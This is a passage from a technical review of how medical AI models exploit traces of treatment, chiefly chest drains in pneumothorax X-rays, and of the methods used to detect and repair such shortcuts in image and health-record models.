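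Deleting the column of orders doesn't solve the problem either. Developers often fill in a missing lactate result with a code such as −1, so the model's input still shows that nobody ordered the test.

Comparing hospitals can't establish whether a predictor is biological, even if it works equally well at all of them. In a worked example by Shahin and colleagues, patients whom the model summarizes identically have outcome rates 9.6 percentage points apart at different hospitals, even though the disease works the same way in both. The gap arises because the hospitals treat different mixes of patients and the model's summaries omit some relevant details. Shahin and colleagues also prove that the rates can be equal even when the biology differs.

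Measuring something in every patient removes the clue, because the decision to test no longer depends on a doctor's suspicion. Hospitals already do this for basic vital signs, though nurses may still take extra readings when they are worried. Doing it for lactate would require many blood tests that patients don't otherwise need.

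## How can dependence on treatment be found before a model is used?

If evaluators suspect an artifact, they can label it and report results separately for cases with and without it, as in the studies of chest drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this schema completion, because it fills in categories missing from the original list of labels. Only the test set needs the new labels, so the work is manageable even if the training set is very large. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also applied the method to a hip-fracture detector with an AUROC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted the fractures by type, which showed that the detector caught 98% of all fractures but only 90% of subtle ones.

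Schema completion can't reveal an artifact that isn't on its list. The list can also go out of date, for example when doctors start using a new device.

### Which films should the cases be compared with?

The AUROC for undrained cases depends on which controls (films without pneumothorax) the evaluators compare them with. Suppose a detector scores the appearance of the lung and adds a bonus if a drain is visible. The lung scores of cases and controls follow bell curves of equal width, and the average case scores 1.5 standard deviations higher than the average control. A drain adds 1 standard deviation to the score, and 10% of controls have one.

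If the average case in a comparison scores *m* standard deviations above the average control, then

AUROC = Φ(*m* / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. When both films have a drain, or neither does, *m* is 1.5. It rises to 2.5 for a drained case against an undrained control and falls to 0.5 for an undrained case against a drained control. The same detector then has these AUROCs:

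| Controls | Drained cases | Undrained cases |
|---|---|---|
| All controls | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Undrained controls only | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Controls with the same drain status | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Controls with the opposite drain status | 0.96 | 0.64 |

Matching cases and controls on drain status completely hides the boost that drains give to a model's measured performance. Pedersen and colleagues appear to have used this design, whereas Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues used only undrained controls, so the performance gaps in the two studies aren't comparable.

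The clearest test uses only misaligned films, meaning undrained cases and drained controls. The bonus for a drain then raises the control's score in every pair, and the AUROC drops to 0.64. When all controls are included, only a tenth of the comparisons for undrained cases involve a drained control, so the bonus has little effect on the result.

The misaligned test also helps answer the objection that undrained pneumothoraces are harder to see. Every row uses the same films of undrained cases, so their difficulty can't explain the fall from 0.86 to 0.64. But the controls change, and drained controls may differ in other ways, such as having air left in the chest that nobody can see. In the 2020 study by Rueckel and colleagues, CheXNet's AUROC in this comparison was 0.55 for the largest pneumothoraces.

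The misaligned score measures how much the model depends on the drain and would be a poor forecast of everyday performance. A triage tool is used on patients before treatment, so its AUROC in use should be closer to the AUROC for undrained cases against undrained controls.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues worry that a regulator could approve a model on its overall result alone. This scenario was hypothetical, and they did not examine any regulator's documents, so their warning is not evidence about what the public summaries for pneumothorax triage software report. To rule the problem out, a summary would have to give the result for undrained cases and the number of films it is based on. The number matters because undrained cases can be scarce. If a model finds 31 of 39 undrained pneumothoraces, its measured sensitivity is 79%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 89%.

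### How good are the drain labels?

*Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) provides the main public set of drain labels. Two members of the team with no medical background studied guides to reading X-rays, then independently looked for drains on 3,709 NIH films labelled "pneumothorax". The team kept the 3,543 films on which both were certain. The dataset, NEATX, also includes labels for four types of tube on 1,011 films from PadChest, a Spanish collection.

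People without medical training seem to recognise drains fairly well. A network trained on the NIH labels detected drains with an AUROC of 0.92 against the non-experts' labels and 0.90 against a radiologist's. On PadChest, the non-experts' drain labels agreed with the collection's own labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The collection's labels come from written reports, which may not mention every drain, so the non-experts may have been right in some of the disagreements.

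Cheplygina and colleagues recommend their labels for training and warn against using them to claim that one algorithm is better than another. The NIH part also contains no controls, which matters for the misaligned test. Sourget and colleagues therefore trained a network on the NEATX labels and used it to label the controls. Its training images showed drains only in patients with pneumothorax, and drains placed for other reasons may look different. This could be one reason it missed drains that Pedersen and colleagues found.

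Label sets also differ in how common drains are. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) counted drains in 49.5% of men's and 42.8% of women's pneumothorax films in the NEATX labels, compared with 80% in the 2019 audit of CheXNet. The difference may be real, because the NEATX team left out every patient whose films the radiologist had labelled, but Olesen and colleagues see it as a reason for caution.

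Mistakes in the drain labels can hide or exaggerate a shortcut. If a fifth of the "undrained" cases in the invented example really had a drain, their AUROC against all controls would be 0.86 instead of 0.83, and the gap between drained and undrained cases would shrink.

The CheXpert drain labels used by Olesen and colleagues cover only 972 films, but they include controls, so evaluators can run a misaligned test without relying on labels from a neural network. The labellers discarded films they couldn't agree on, so the drains that are hardest to see may be missing.

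### Searching the errors for a pattern

An expert can look for an unknown artifact by examining the model's mistakes for what they have in common. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this error auditing, and it is how a radiologist first noticed that CheXNet was missing undrained pneumothoraces. The method takes less work than labelling every possible subgroup, but it depends on the expert recognising the pattern. A rare but dangerous kind of error may appear too seldom to stand out.

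Software can sort the films first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the pneumothorax films into two to five groups based on the values that CheXNet computes just before its final output. Drains appeared in 17% of the films in a group with many errors and 84% of those in a group with few.

The same method failed on the MURA bone X-rays. The model was much better at recognising metal hardware than degenerative joint disease, but hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error group and 26% of the low-error group, and joint disease in 12% and 8%. The method succeeded with drains, but the team had already found that problem by looking at errors, so they were testing the method on a known answer. Someone who did not know about drains would still have had to examine the two groups and notice the tubes.

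### Drains behind a gap between men and women

Olesen and colleagues developed this idea into slice discovery, where a "slice" is a group of similar cases. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, to detect pneumothorax. They added a layer that compresses the network's internal description of each film to 128 numbers, then grouped films with similar numbers. They grouped cases and controls separately to avoid mixing missed cases with false alarms. They then ordered the groups by Brier score, which reflects both ranking and calibration and doesn't require a cut-off.

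The best and worst groups differed in how many drains they contained. The network also gave higher probabilities to films with drains in both datasets, in both sexes, and whether or not the film showed a pneumothorax. According to one sentence in the paper, the worst group of pneumothorax films had more drains than average. This is probably an error, because the higher probabilities should make pneumothorax films with drains easier to classify correctly, leaving fewer of them in the worst group.

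The drains helped to explain why chest X-ray models often perform differently for men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) tested whether breast tissue was responsible by cropping out the lower two-fifths of every image, but the performance gap remained.

In the CheXpert films that Olesen and colleagues used, about half of both men and women with pneumothorax had a drain, but among controls, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had one. A model that responds to drains will therefore raise more false alarms in men. At these rates, a rule based only on drains would have an AUROC of 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women.

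When the team tested its network on CheXpert films with the natural mix of films with and without drains, the AUROCs for men and women differed significantly (p < 0.001). When the same share of men's and women's films showed drains, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). This is good evidence that drains caused much of the gap on these films, although the test could have missed a small remaining difference.

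The balanced test is weaker evidence about the NIH films, because Olesen and colleagues had no drain labels for the NIH controls and could not repeat it there. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* found large gaps only when models were tested on those films, whichever collection they were trained on.

They also searched for a shortcut in the detection of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. After looking at the best and worst groups, they suspected the wires of ECG monitors and checked 100 films from each:

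| | Wires in the best group | Wires in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| No atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

The network did well when wires and atelectasis appeared together and badly when they didn't, as it would if it used the wires as a clue. Labelling 400 films was enough to reveal this because the search had already picked out the informative ones. But the team didn't repeat the test with wires equally common in films with and without atelectasis. The wires are also a sign of monitoring rather than treatment, and people who need monitoring may differ in other ways that affect the network.

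### Groups that nobody can name

A search can also return a group with many errors and no obvious explanation. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) divided 22,281 CheXpert test films into 15 groups and measured how accurately a network detected an enlarged heart in each. Accuracy was around 90% in most groups, but the search consistently found some below 60%. When they divided the films by 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other illnesses, they found no group that low.

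The poorly performing groups did not match any recorded attribute well, so it is unclear what a developer should fix. Some groups may not share a visual feature, because the method groups images partly by the model's own predictions and may simply be collecting its false alarms. In skin photographs, for example, the search found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the model's accuracy was 5%, close to the roughly 2% it would score by calling every lesion malignant.

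*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids unnamed groups by starting from a list of attributes, such as age or image quality. Its system, CAPRA, estimates these attributes from the image itself, after calibration on a small set of images for which they are known. In one collection of eye photographs, most of the benefit came from labelling 2% to 5% of the data. The chest X-ray test covered sex, age and view direction, but no devices. To check for drains, developers would have to add them to the list and label some images, so the method reduces the labelling but still requires someone to suspect the artifact.

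### Looking inside the model

Other methods examine how a network reaches its predictions. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* describes one that works backwards from a prediction and calculates how much each internal unit contributed to it. The method places films for which the network used similar units close together on a map, and a person inspects any group that lies apart from the rest.

The researchers tried this on a network trained to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert films. They found a separate group of films with pacemakers, as well as a set of internal units that responded to the devices. A second method, which groups films by typical patterns in the network's reasoning, did not clearly isolate the pacemakers. All of its patterns relied heavily on one unit that seemed to respond to such devices.

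Pacemaker labels already existed for these films, so the researchers knew what they might find. Still, the method can save labelling work. From a set of known examples, they calculated a direction in the network's internal values that corresponded to pacemakers, then ranked other films along it. This ranking identified pacemakers with an AUROC of 0.98 at a late layer but only 0.70 at an early layer. Some of the highest-ranked films without a pacemaker label did show a pacemaker.

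These methods may not flag a common artifact as unusual. When the researchers added artificial noise to half of the ECGs showing one heart condition, the altered recordings formed a group but did not stand apart from the others. The methods could miss chest drains in the same way, since in many collections most pneumothorax films show one. They might instead flag the patients without drains as the unusual group.

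Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, look for warning signs during training. They measure prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before its classification of an image stops changing. An easy feature needs few layers, and networks learn it early. In one experiment, each picture combined an item of clothing with a second image that also gave away the answer:

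| Second image | Average prediction depth of second image | Accuracy on similar pictures | Accuracy with second image blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 2.2 | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| Aeroplane or car | 6.8 | 99.12% | 98.95% |

The clothing had an average depth of 3.9. The network relied on the digit, which was easier than the clothing, but not on the photograph of a vehicle, which was harder. Accuracy on similar pictures was almost the same in both cases, so checking it would not have revealed the reliance on the digit.

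In their experiments, the sign of an easy shortcut appeared within the first two passes through the training data, early enough for a developer to stop and investigate. But a genuine sign of disease can also be easy to learn, as a very enlarged heart might be, so the developer still has to find out which feature the early layers are using.

### Adding or erasing the device

Once evaluators suspect that a model relies on a particular trace of treatment, they can edit that trace into or out of an image and see whether the prediction changes. Each patient then serves as their own control, so it doesn't matter whether treated patients are generally sicker. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues cite an experiment by Winkler and colleagues in which adding skin markings to magnified skin photographs could reverse a network's answer.

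*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* reports similar tests with artificial marks. The researchers added a mark to some of the training images in one class, such as films of enlarged hearts, and to none in the other classes. They then tested a ResNet-50 on ordinary images and on the same images with the mark added to all of them:

| Images | Mark | Share of the class marked in training | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, all images marked |
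|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Extra brightness | 10% | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Digestive tract | Timestamp | 10% | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Skin lesions | Black circle | 20% | 0.87 | 0.28 |

The networks learned to depend on marks that appeared in only a small share of the images in one class, and their accuracy on ordinary images did not reveal this dependence. When present, the marks always indicated that class. Real devices are less reliable indicators, so a network may depend on them less.

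To test whether a model depends on a device, evaluators could copy a real device from one image into others. They could also erase it with an image generator, as Weng and colleagues did with pacemakers. Either edit can mislead, because the network may respond to a pasted tube's unnatural appearance, and a generator may alter the heart or lung along with the device. Weng and colleagues estimated the effect of the generator's unintended changes with a network trained on balanced data.

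An editing test also doesn't measure how well a model detects disease. A detector whose score stays the same when someone erases the drain from the image could still miss most untreated pneumothoraces, so evaluators also need results for undrained cases.

### Checks for health records

For models built on records, the simplest equivalent of erasing a device from an image is ablation, which means removing a group of inputs, retraining the model and comparing the scores. The ventilator test described earlier is an example. Yang and colleagues caution that a single ablation can't establish how much clinicians' judgement contributed. A small drop in the score does not prove that the model didn't rely on the removed information, because other inputs may carry it too. If a worried clinician placed an order and also had blood pressure checked more often, the extra readings still show the worry after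 the order is deleted. A large drop is also ambiguous, because the deleted inputs may have described the patient's body as well.

Evaluators can check timestamps for temporal leakage. Yang and colleagues recommend recording when staff collected a sample, when the laboratory produced the result and when clinicians could see it. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 06:00 and the result appears in the record at 08:00. A prediction made at 07:00 must not use that result, even if the database files it under 06:00. Evaluators also need the values as they first appeared, because a hospital's final database may contain later corrections.

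A model can pass these checks and still depend on orders that doctors placed because they were worried. Evaluators can test for this by counting only predictions made before a recognition proxy, as Kamran and colleagues did with Epic's first sepsis model. The result depends on the proxy, and Yang and colleagues compare four kinds:

| Proxy | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written suspicion | A ward note mentioning a possible bile leak | Staff may write it late or not at all |
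| Investigation | A blood culture, lactate test or unplanned scan | Some tests are routine screening |
| Treatment | Antibiotics or a transfer to intensive care | The doctor has already made a decision |
| Formal documentation | A diagnosis code or complication grade | It may follow the first concern by days |

They advise evaluators to choose the proxy before seeing the results, then repeat the analysis with other plausible ones, because a model's prediction may come before the first antibiotic but after the first culture. Evaluators also have to decide in advance how to handle patients who have no such entry, since a missing order doesn't mean that nobody was worried.

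### Was there anything to recognise yet?

Yang and colleagues propose these checks as part of a wider framework, which has two questions to answer before a hospital uses a model. Is the information behind the model's performance available when help is most needed? Has anyone tested the model under the conditions in which the hospital will use it? For a tool meant to raise suspicion of a disease, the answer to the first question is no if the model needs results from tests that doctors order only after they suspect that disease.

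A stronger claim is that a model detects a change in the patient before clinicians do. To support it, evaluators need to know when the change first became recognisable, which a recorded order doesn't show. Yang and colleagues propose asking independent reviewers to judge, at a series of set times, whether the patient has departed from the expected course. The reviewers see only what was in the record by each time, and not the model's output, later treatment or the outcome. The sample includes patients who later had a complication and patients who didn't, so reviewers can't infer the outcome from a patient's inclusion. To prevent hindsight bias, reviewers either lock each answer before seeing the next part of the record or judge only one time point per patient.

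Suppose the reviewers answer "no" for a patient's record at 06:00 and "yes" at 12:00, and a doctor orders a scan at 18:00. The change became recognisable after 06:00 and no later than 12:00, so the order came 6 to 12 hours after the evidence was sufficient. The meaning of an alert depends on when it sounds:

| Time of alert | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 05:00 | A prediction of a change that was not yet recognisable |
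| 09:00 | Unclear, because the change may or may not have been recognisable |
| 14:00 | Recognition of the change, 4 hours before the order |
| 20:00 | Too late to show recognition before the order |

The framework sets three tests for this stronger claim. The reviewers' judgements must be clinically valid and reproducible. The model's probabilities must agree with those judgements across all the patients, and evaluators must report how many false alerts it raises. Finally, the model's alerts must come before the recognition proxy. The model should run silently during the evaluation, since an alert that staff can see may prompt the order.

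Yang and colleagues present no data, so it is unknown how well reviewers would agree or how much their time would cost. The reviewers' answers may also depend partly on clinicians' judgement, because reviewers see everything in the record up to each time point, including extra measurements that a worried nurse took.

The timing test also leaves out patients whose change the staff never recognised, because they have no order to compare with the alert. The test of agreement with the reviewers does include these patients. To learn whether an alarm would find them, a hospital would need separate agreement results for patients with no recorded suspicion, test or treatment.

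## Which repairs work for image models?

Once tests show that a detector depends on drains, a developer can label the training films in more detail, change how much each film counts in training, or correct the finished model's scores. The developer can also train the model to report drains as a separate finding, as Seah and colleagues did with their product, or use transfer learning, as Jabbour and colleagues did.

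Most studies of these repairs measure the AUROC on misaligned films, meaning undrained cases against drained controls. A rule that detects only drains scores 0 on these films and 1 on aligned films (drained cases against undrained controls). A successful repair should therefore raise the misaligned score and may lower the aligned one. A drop in the aligned score doesn't necessarily mean the model has become worse at reading lungs, because the drains had inflated the earlier score.

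### Showing the model where the disease is

A yes-or-no label applies to a whole X-ray, so a drain anywhere in an X-ray labelled "pneumothorax" helps a network predict the label. If the network instead has to mark the area a radiologist outlined as pneumothorax, most of the drain lies outside the outline and counts as normal.

In 2021, Rueckel and colleagues compared two prototypes that both locate and classify pneumothoraces. They tested them on 677 X-rays with a one-sided pneumothorax and 2,302 controls, all of patients lying on their backs:

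| | First prototype | Second prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Training films | 112,120 | 75,067 |
| Pneumothorax films with an outline | 47% | 100% |
| AUROC, cases without a drain | 0.601 | 0.831 |
| AUROC, cases with a drain | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Gap | 0.166 | 0.061 |

The second prototype was much better at finding undrained cases, and the difference in performance between drained and undrained cases shrank by almost two-thirds. For air gaps wider than 1 cm, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but only 101 undrained cases were that large, so the test could have missed a modest difference. The team suggests that the model still depended somewhat on drains for smaller air gaps because annotators could outline only those that were large enough, which left few small examples for training.

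The improvement can't be attributed to the outlines alone, because the training data also changed. The second prototype's training set excluded pneumothorax films that software had labelled from written reports, and 58% of its films came from new clinical sites. About 3% came from the hospital that supplied the test films. The first prototype already had outlines for nearly half of its pneumothorax films, yet its overall AUROC was 0.726, while models trained without any outlines reached 0.778. Either outlines for half the cases are not enough, or much of the improvement came from the cleaner labels and more varied sources.

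Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*, made a cleaner comparison by changing only the labels. They used SIIM-ACR, a public competition dataset of 12,047 chest X-rays in which experts had outlined every pneumothorax. From the outlines they also made rectangular boxes and yes-or-no labels, then trained a model on each:

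| Training labels | AUROC, all test films | AUROC, misaligned films |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.909 | 0.455 |
| Boxes | 0.924 | 0.720 |
| Outlines | 0.933 | 0.820 |

This is good evidence that location labels themselves reduce dependence on drains. The overall AUROC barely changed, so a developer looking only at that score would see little reason to pay for outlines.

Outlines are expensive. Saab and colleagues assume one second per click, 45 clicks per outline and a clinician paid $100 an hour. At those rates, boxes for 10,000 pneumothorax films would cost about $280 more than yes-or-no labels, and outlines about $12,200 more. With only 300 outlined pneumothoraces, the misaligned AUROC was still about 0.20 higher than with yes-or-no labels.

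The method works less well when the shortcut overlaps the disease. Saab and colleagues repeated the experiment on photographs of skin lesions, where hair, rulers and ink can lie on or near the lesion. Outlines raised the AUROC from 0.359 to 0.727 on a test set that reversed the associations in the training data, but boxes lowered it to 0.305. The boxes covered about 50% more of the image than the outlines, so they included more of the misleading objects. A chest drain also overlaps the disease, since its tip often lies in the trapped air, and its position is a clue to where the air is. Saab and colleagues give this as one reason their outline model still did worse on misaligned films. Another is that drained cases may be more extreme and easier to see.

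Researchers can also use location labels to penalise an ordinary classifier during training for using anything outside the abnormal area. *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization* (2022) found that such methods classified medical images no better than ordinary training. Restricting which parts of an image a network uses may therefore be less effective than training it to mark the disease.

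Some pneumothoraces remain hard to find whatever labels are used. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images for reuse in many tasks. The networks were kept fixed, and only a simple classifier was trained on top of each. Most models classified small pneumothoraces well when a drain was present, but none did better than chance without one.

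Models that had to outline the small pneumothoraces did badly whether or not the image showed a drain. After further training of the whole network, the best model's outlines had a Dice score of 0.308 without a drain and 0.248 with one, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (perfect overlap). The drain therefore gave the model no advantage in this task.

### Giving rare films more weight

If a developer knows which training films show a drain, an easier repair is to give more weight to films that show a pneumothorax or a drain but not both. In the invented set of 1,000 films, only 20 show an untreated pneumothorax, while 810 show neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. To give all four combinations equal influence, a developer would count each of the 20 films 12.5 times and each of the 810 about 0.3 times. A drain would then be equally common in weighted cases and controls, so detecting it alone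 would no longer reduce the training error. But the 20 films would supply a quarter of the training signal, and a large network may memorise them.

Researchers have developed several versions of this idea:

- **Group-robust training** adjusts the model to reduce the error of whichever group is doing worst. It needs to know each film's group.
- **Just Train Twice (JTT)** trains a model once, treats its errors on the training films as a sign of misaligned cases, and gives those films more weight in a second round.
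- **GEORGE** sorts films into clusters according to the first model's internal description of them, then applies group-robust training to the clusters.
- **Deep feature reweighting (DFR)** keeps the trained network fixed and retrains only its last layer on a small set in which drains and disease are unrelated.

JTT and GEORGE don't require anyone to label drains, but they recover only part of the loss. When Saab and colleagues trained models with them on the same yes-or-no labels, JTT raised the misaligned AUROC from 0.455 to 0.559 and GEORGE raised it to 0.634, both below the 0.720 achieved with boxes. Both methods depend on guessing the groups correctly. JTT may also give extra weight to films that software has wrongly labelled "pneumothorax", because these look like errors too.

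Weighting works better when the developer has labels for the shortcut, even rough ones. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) used CheXpert films showing either a pneumothorax or no abnormality, and treated any medical device as the shortcut. In each class, about 98% of the training films had the same device label and 2% had the other. An expert labelled a few films with and without devices. Software then labelled each remaining film by checking whether the network's description of it was closer to the average for films with devices or without them.

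Their main measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of disease and device:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.6% | 0.690 |
| JTT | 57.3% | 0.787 |
| DFR | 58.6% | 0.755 |
| Weighting by group | 71.0% | 0.888 |
| SpurCon | 73.0% | 0.889 |

SpurCon trains a small extra network to give films with the same diagnosis similar representations. The training most strongly emphasizes pairs from the same patient that differ only in whether a device is present. This improved on plain weighting, which takes a few lines of code, by only two percentage points.

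JTT and DFR may have scored low partly because they started from a weaker network. Nadir and colleagues ran them on one first trained on everyday photographs, whereas the other three methods used one trained on biomedical images and text. The task was also easier than the one a model would face in a hospital, because the controls had no abnormality. The results combine all devices, so they don't show how well each method handles drains.

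In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) tested DFR on drains. DFR raised a DenseNet-121's misaligned AUROC from 0.226 to 0.452, so drained controls still outranked undrained cases more than half the time. The result varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

Kina and Petersen's own repair corrects the network's output without changing the network. They built training sets from CheXpert and SIIM-ACR in which 75% of pneumothorax films and 25% of controls showed a drain. If there are equal numbers of cases and controls, 75% of films with a drain show pneumothorax, compared with 25% of films without one. A model calibrated on this data will therefore overestimate the probability of pneumothorax when a drain is present and underestimate it when none is, if it is used on films where drains and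 disease are unrelated.

The correction moves each score from the prevalence in its own group to a prevalence shared by both. If *r* is the model's score, *p* the prevalence in the film's group and *q* the shared prevalence, the new score is

(*q* / *p*) × *r* / [(*q* / *p*) × *r* + ((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)) × (1 − *r*)]

Suppose a film with a drain has a score of 0.75, the prevalence in its group is 0.75, and the shared prevalence is 0.5. The first term is (0.5 / 0.75) × 0.75 = 0.5 and the second is (0.5 / 0.25) × 0.25 = 0.5, so the new score is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. A film without a drain that has a score of 0.25, in a group with prevalence 0.25, also moves to 0.5. The new scores should be equal because neither original score contained any evidence beyond the presence or absence of the drain.

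The correction can also reverse the ranking of two films. The score of a film with a drain falls from 0.9 to 0.75, while the score of a film without one rises from 0.6 to 0.82. On the log-odds scale derived earlier, the formula removes the constant that the model added for a drain or subtracted for its absence.

A real model's scores may not be well calibrated to begin with, so Kina and Petersen don't apply the formula directly. They fit a separate correction curve for drained and undrained validation films, weighting the films so that cases and controls count equally in each group. They tested this on a DenseNet-121 and on two foundation models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, which they kept frozen while training a small classifier on top. These are the CheXpert results, averaged over ten training runs:

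| Model | Aligned AUROC, before → after | Misaligned AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.995 → 0.73 | 0.23 → 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.893 → 0.757 | 0.568 → 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.898 → 0.730 | 0.642 → 0.893 |

Before the correction, the DenseNet seemed to have learned little except how to detect drains. Afterwards, it ranked aligned and misaligned films equally well, and much better than chance. The correction did not change the network itself, so the network must already have contained information about the lung. Kina and Petersen conclude that the problem was mainly in how the last layers used that information.

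The foundation models' results suggest that the correction can go too far. After the correction, both models did better on misaligned films than on aligned ones, which would happen if a drain now lowered the predicted probability of pneumothorax. The test set was very small, so chance differences between the films could also explain this.

The test set held only 100 films, 25 for each combination of drain and disease, so each AUROC compares 25 cases with 25 controls. With so few films, an AUROC of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.87, by a standard approximation. The small spread between training runs doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because every run was tested on the same 100 films.

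The skew was artificial, and most of the drain labels came from a detector that Kina and Petersen trained on a small labelled set. The detector had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test films, and they kept only the CheXpert films on which it was most confident. This would often have excluded films with faint or partly hidden drains. They report that recalibration did better on SIIM-ACR than the box-based method of Saab and colleagues, but they do not claim that it did better than using outlines.

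To recalibrate, a hospital also has to know whether each new film shows a drain, which the other repairs don't require. With prevalences of 0.75 and 0.25, a hospital that mistakes a drained film for an undrained one multiplies the odds by 3 instead of dividing them by 3, which makes them nine times too high. A hospital with both kinds of film would therefore need a reliable drain detector.

Before treatment, this requirement is easy to meet because nobody has a drain. But recalibration then applies the same curve to every film, so it normally leaves the AUROC among untreated patients unchanged. The increase from 0.23 to 0.73 comes entirely from changing how drained films rank relative to undrained ones. Kina and Petersen don't report how well the models ranked undrained films against each other, so we can't tell from their results how well a corrected model would rank patients awaiting diagnosis.

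The correction could still improve a triage tool, because it raises untreated patients' probabilities where they are too low. To get real probabilities, the hospital has to set the shared prevalence to the prevalence among the patients it will test.

Kina and Petersen also tried to build the correction into training. They penalised the network whenever its average score differed between drained and undrained cases, or between drained and undrained controls. The trained model can then score a new film without being given its drain status. On MedImageInsight, this produced an aligned AUROC of 0.773 and a misaligned AUROC of 0.890, slightly better overall than recalibration. On SIIM-ACR, the misaligned AUROC was only 0.613, compared with 0.496 after ordinary training.

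### Handing the repair to a language model

All these methods take some skill to implement. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (April 2026), Zhao, Hauke and colleagues tested whether a clinician could request a repair in plain language and have it implemented by coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. The clinician asked for a pneumothorax classifier and warned about chest drains. Claude Opus 4.6, which did not see the test films, then wrote the code and revised it in up to 30 rounds, keeping the changes that improved results on validation films.

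The classifier used SIIM-ACR, which has no drain labels, so the system first built a drain detector from the NEATX labels. The detector estimated that 59.9% of pneumothorax films and 10.2% of controls showed a drain. The agent then combined several known methods. It balanced the four combinations of drain and disease in each training batch. It added a second output to predict the drain and trained the network to make that output fail. To discourage overconfident predictions, it blended pairs of training films and softened their labels.

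Zhao and colleagues compared the result with a model trained without these measures:

| | Without the repair | With the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Median score of controls with a drain | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Share of false alarms that had a drain | 60% | 31% |
| Correlation between pneumothorax score and drain score | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Same correlation, adjusted for the true diagnosis | 0.48 | 0.26 |

The last row is the most informative, because even a perfect detector's scores would correlate with drains. The repair removed nearly half of the remaining association. The share of false alarms that came from patients with drains is harder to interpret, since it could fall simply because the model raised more false alarms in patients without them. Controls with drains received lower scores after the repair, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was real.

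These figures mostly describe false alarms in treated patients and don't show whether the new model misses fewer untreated ones. The drain labels are also weak, because the same detector supplied them for both training and evaluation. The detector scored almost perfectly on held-out NEATX films, but the NIH part of NEATX contains no controls, so that score is little evidence of its accuracy on NIH controls. Zhao and colleagues also caution that the clinician had named the shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent could find an unknown one.

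*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* describes an attempt to do that. The researchers used the training set described earlier, in which every pneumothorax film had a drain and no other film did. Weighting can't help with this set because it has no misaligned films to count more heavily. They split the internal values of a frozen X-ray network into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated the two classes. Claude Opus 5.5 then described what each feature responded to and rated how likely that was to be something other than evidence of disease.

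In one version of the instructions, the researchers asked the model about tubes and lines. In the other, they asked only about misleading cues in general, and the model still picked out drains, along with ECG wires, printed text and image borders. The researchers then trained the classifier with a penalty for changing its answer when these features changed. The network could still represent the drain, but the penalty discouraged the classifier from using it.

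Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result, including some that used the general instructions. This suggests that a language model can recognise a shortcut that nobody has named.

The method still used drain labels in other ways. The researchers chose its settings on validation films with known drain status, and they appear to have calculated the directions to penalise from films balanced by drain status. The test was also small, with 25 patients in each group. Even the balanced result of 56.0% is only slightly better than guessing, so removing the shortcut did not produce a useful detector.

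### What the developer has to know

The repairs differ in what they require before training and when the model is used:

| Repair | Must someone name the shortcut? | Extra labels | Drain status needed for new films? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines or boxes | No | Location of the disease | No |
| JTT or GEORGE | No | None | No |
| Weighting by group | Yes | Drain status of training films, which software can estimate from a few examples | No |
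| DFR | Yes | Drain status of a small balanced set | No |
| Recalibration | Yes | Drain status of validation films | Yes |
| Penalising features chosen by a language model | No | Drain status of validation films, in the one test so far | No |

Outlines have the strongest results among the methods that don't require anyone to name the shortcut. Rueckel and colleagues argue that outlines should also protect against unnoticed shortcuts, such as other catheters, because they direct the network to the disease rather than away from one particular object. They tested this only for drains, and the skin photographs show that outlines can fail when the misleading object lies on top of the disease.

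Once drains are known to be a shortcut, labelling them is much cheaper than outlining disease. At one click per film and the hourly rate Saab and colleagues assume, marking whether each of 10,000 films shows a drain would cost about $280, plus the time to look at each film. With these labels, a developer can weight the training films by group and score the model separately on cases without a drain. Even a repair that needs no drain labels for training needs some to test whether it worked.

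## How can models built on health records be made to work before treatment?

A health record stores each treatment as a separate entry, usually with a time attached, so developers can exclude treatments from a model's input more easily than they can remove a drain from an X-ray. They still have to decide which entries to include, and that depends on when the hospital will use the prediction.

### Choosing the inputs and the label

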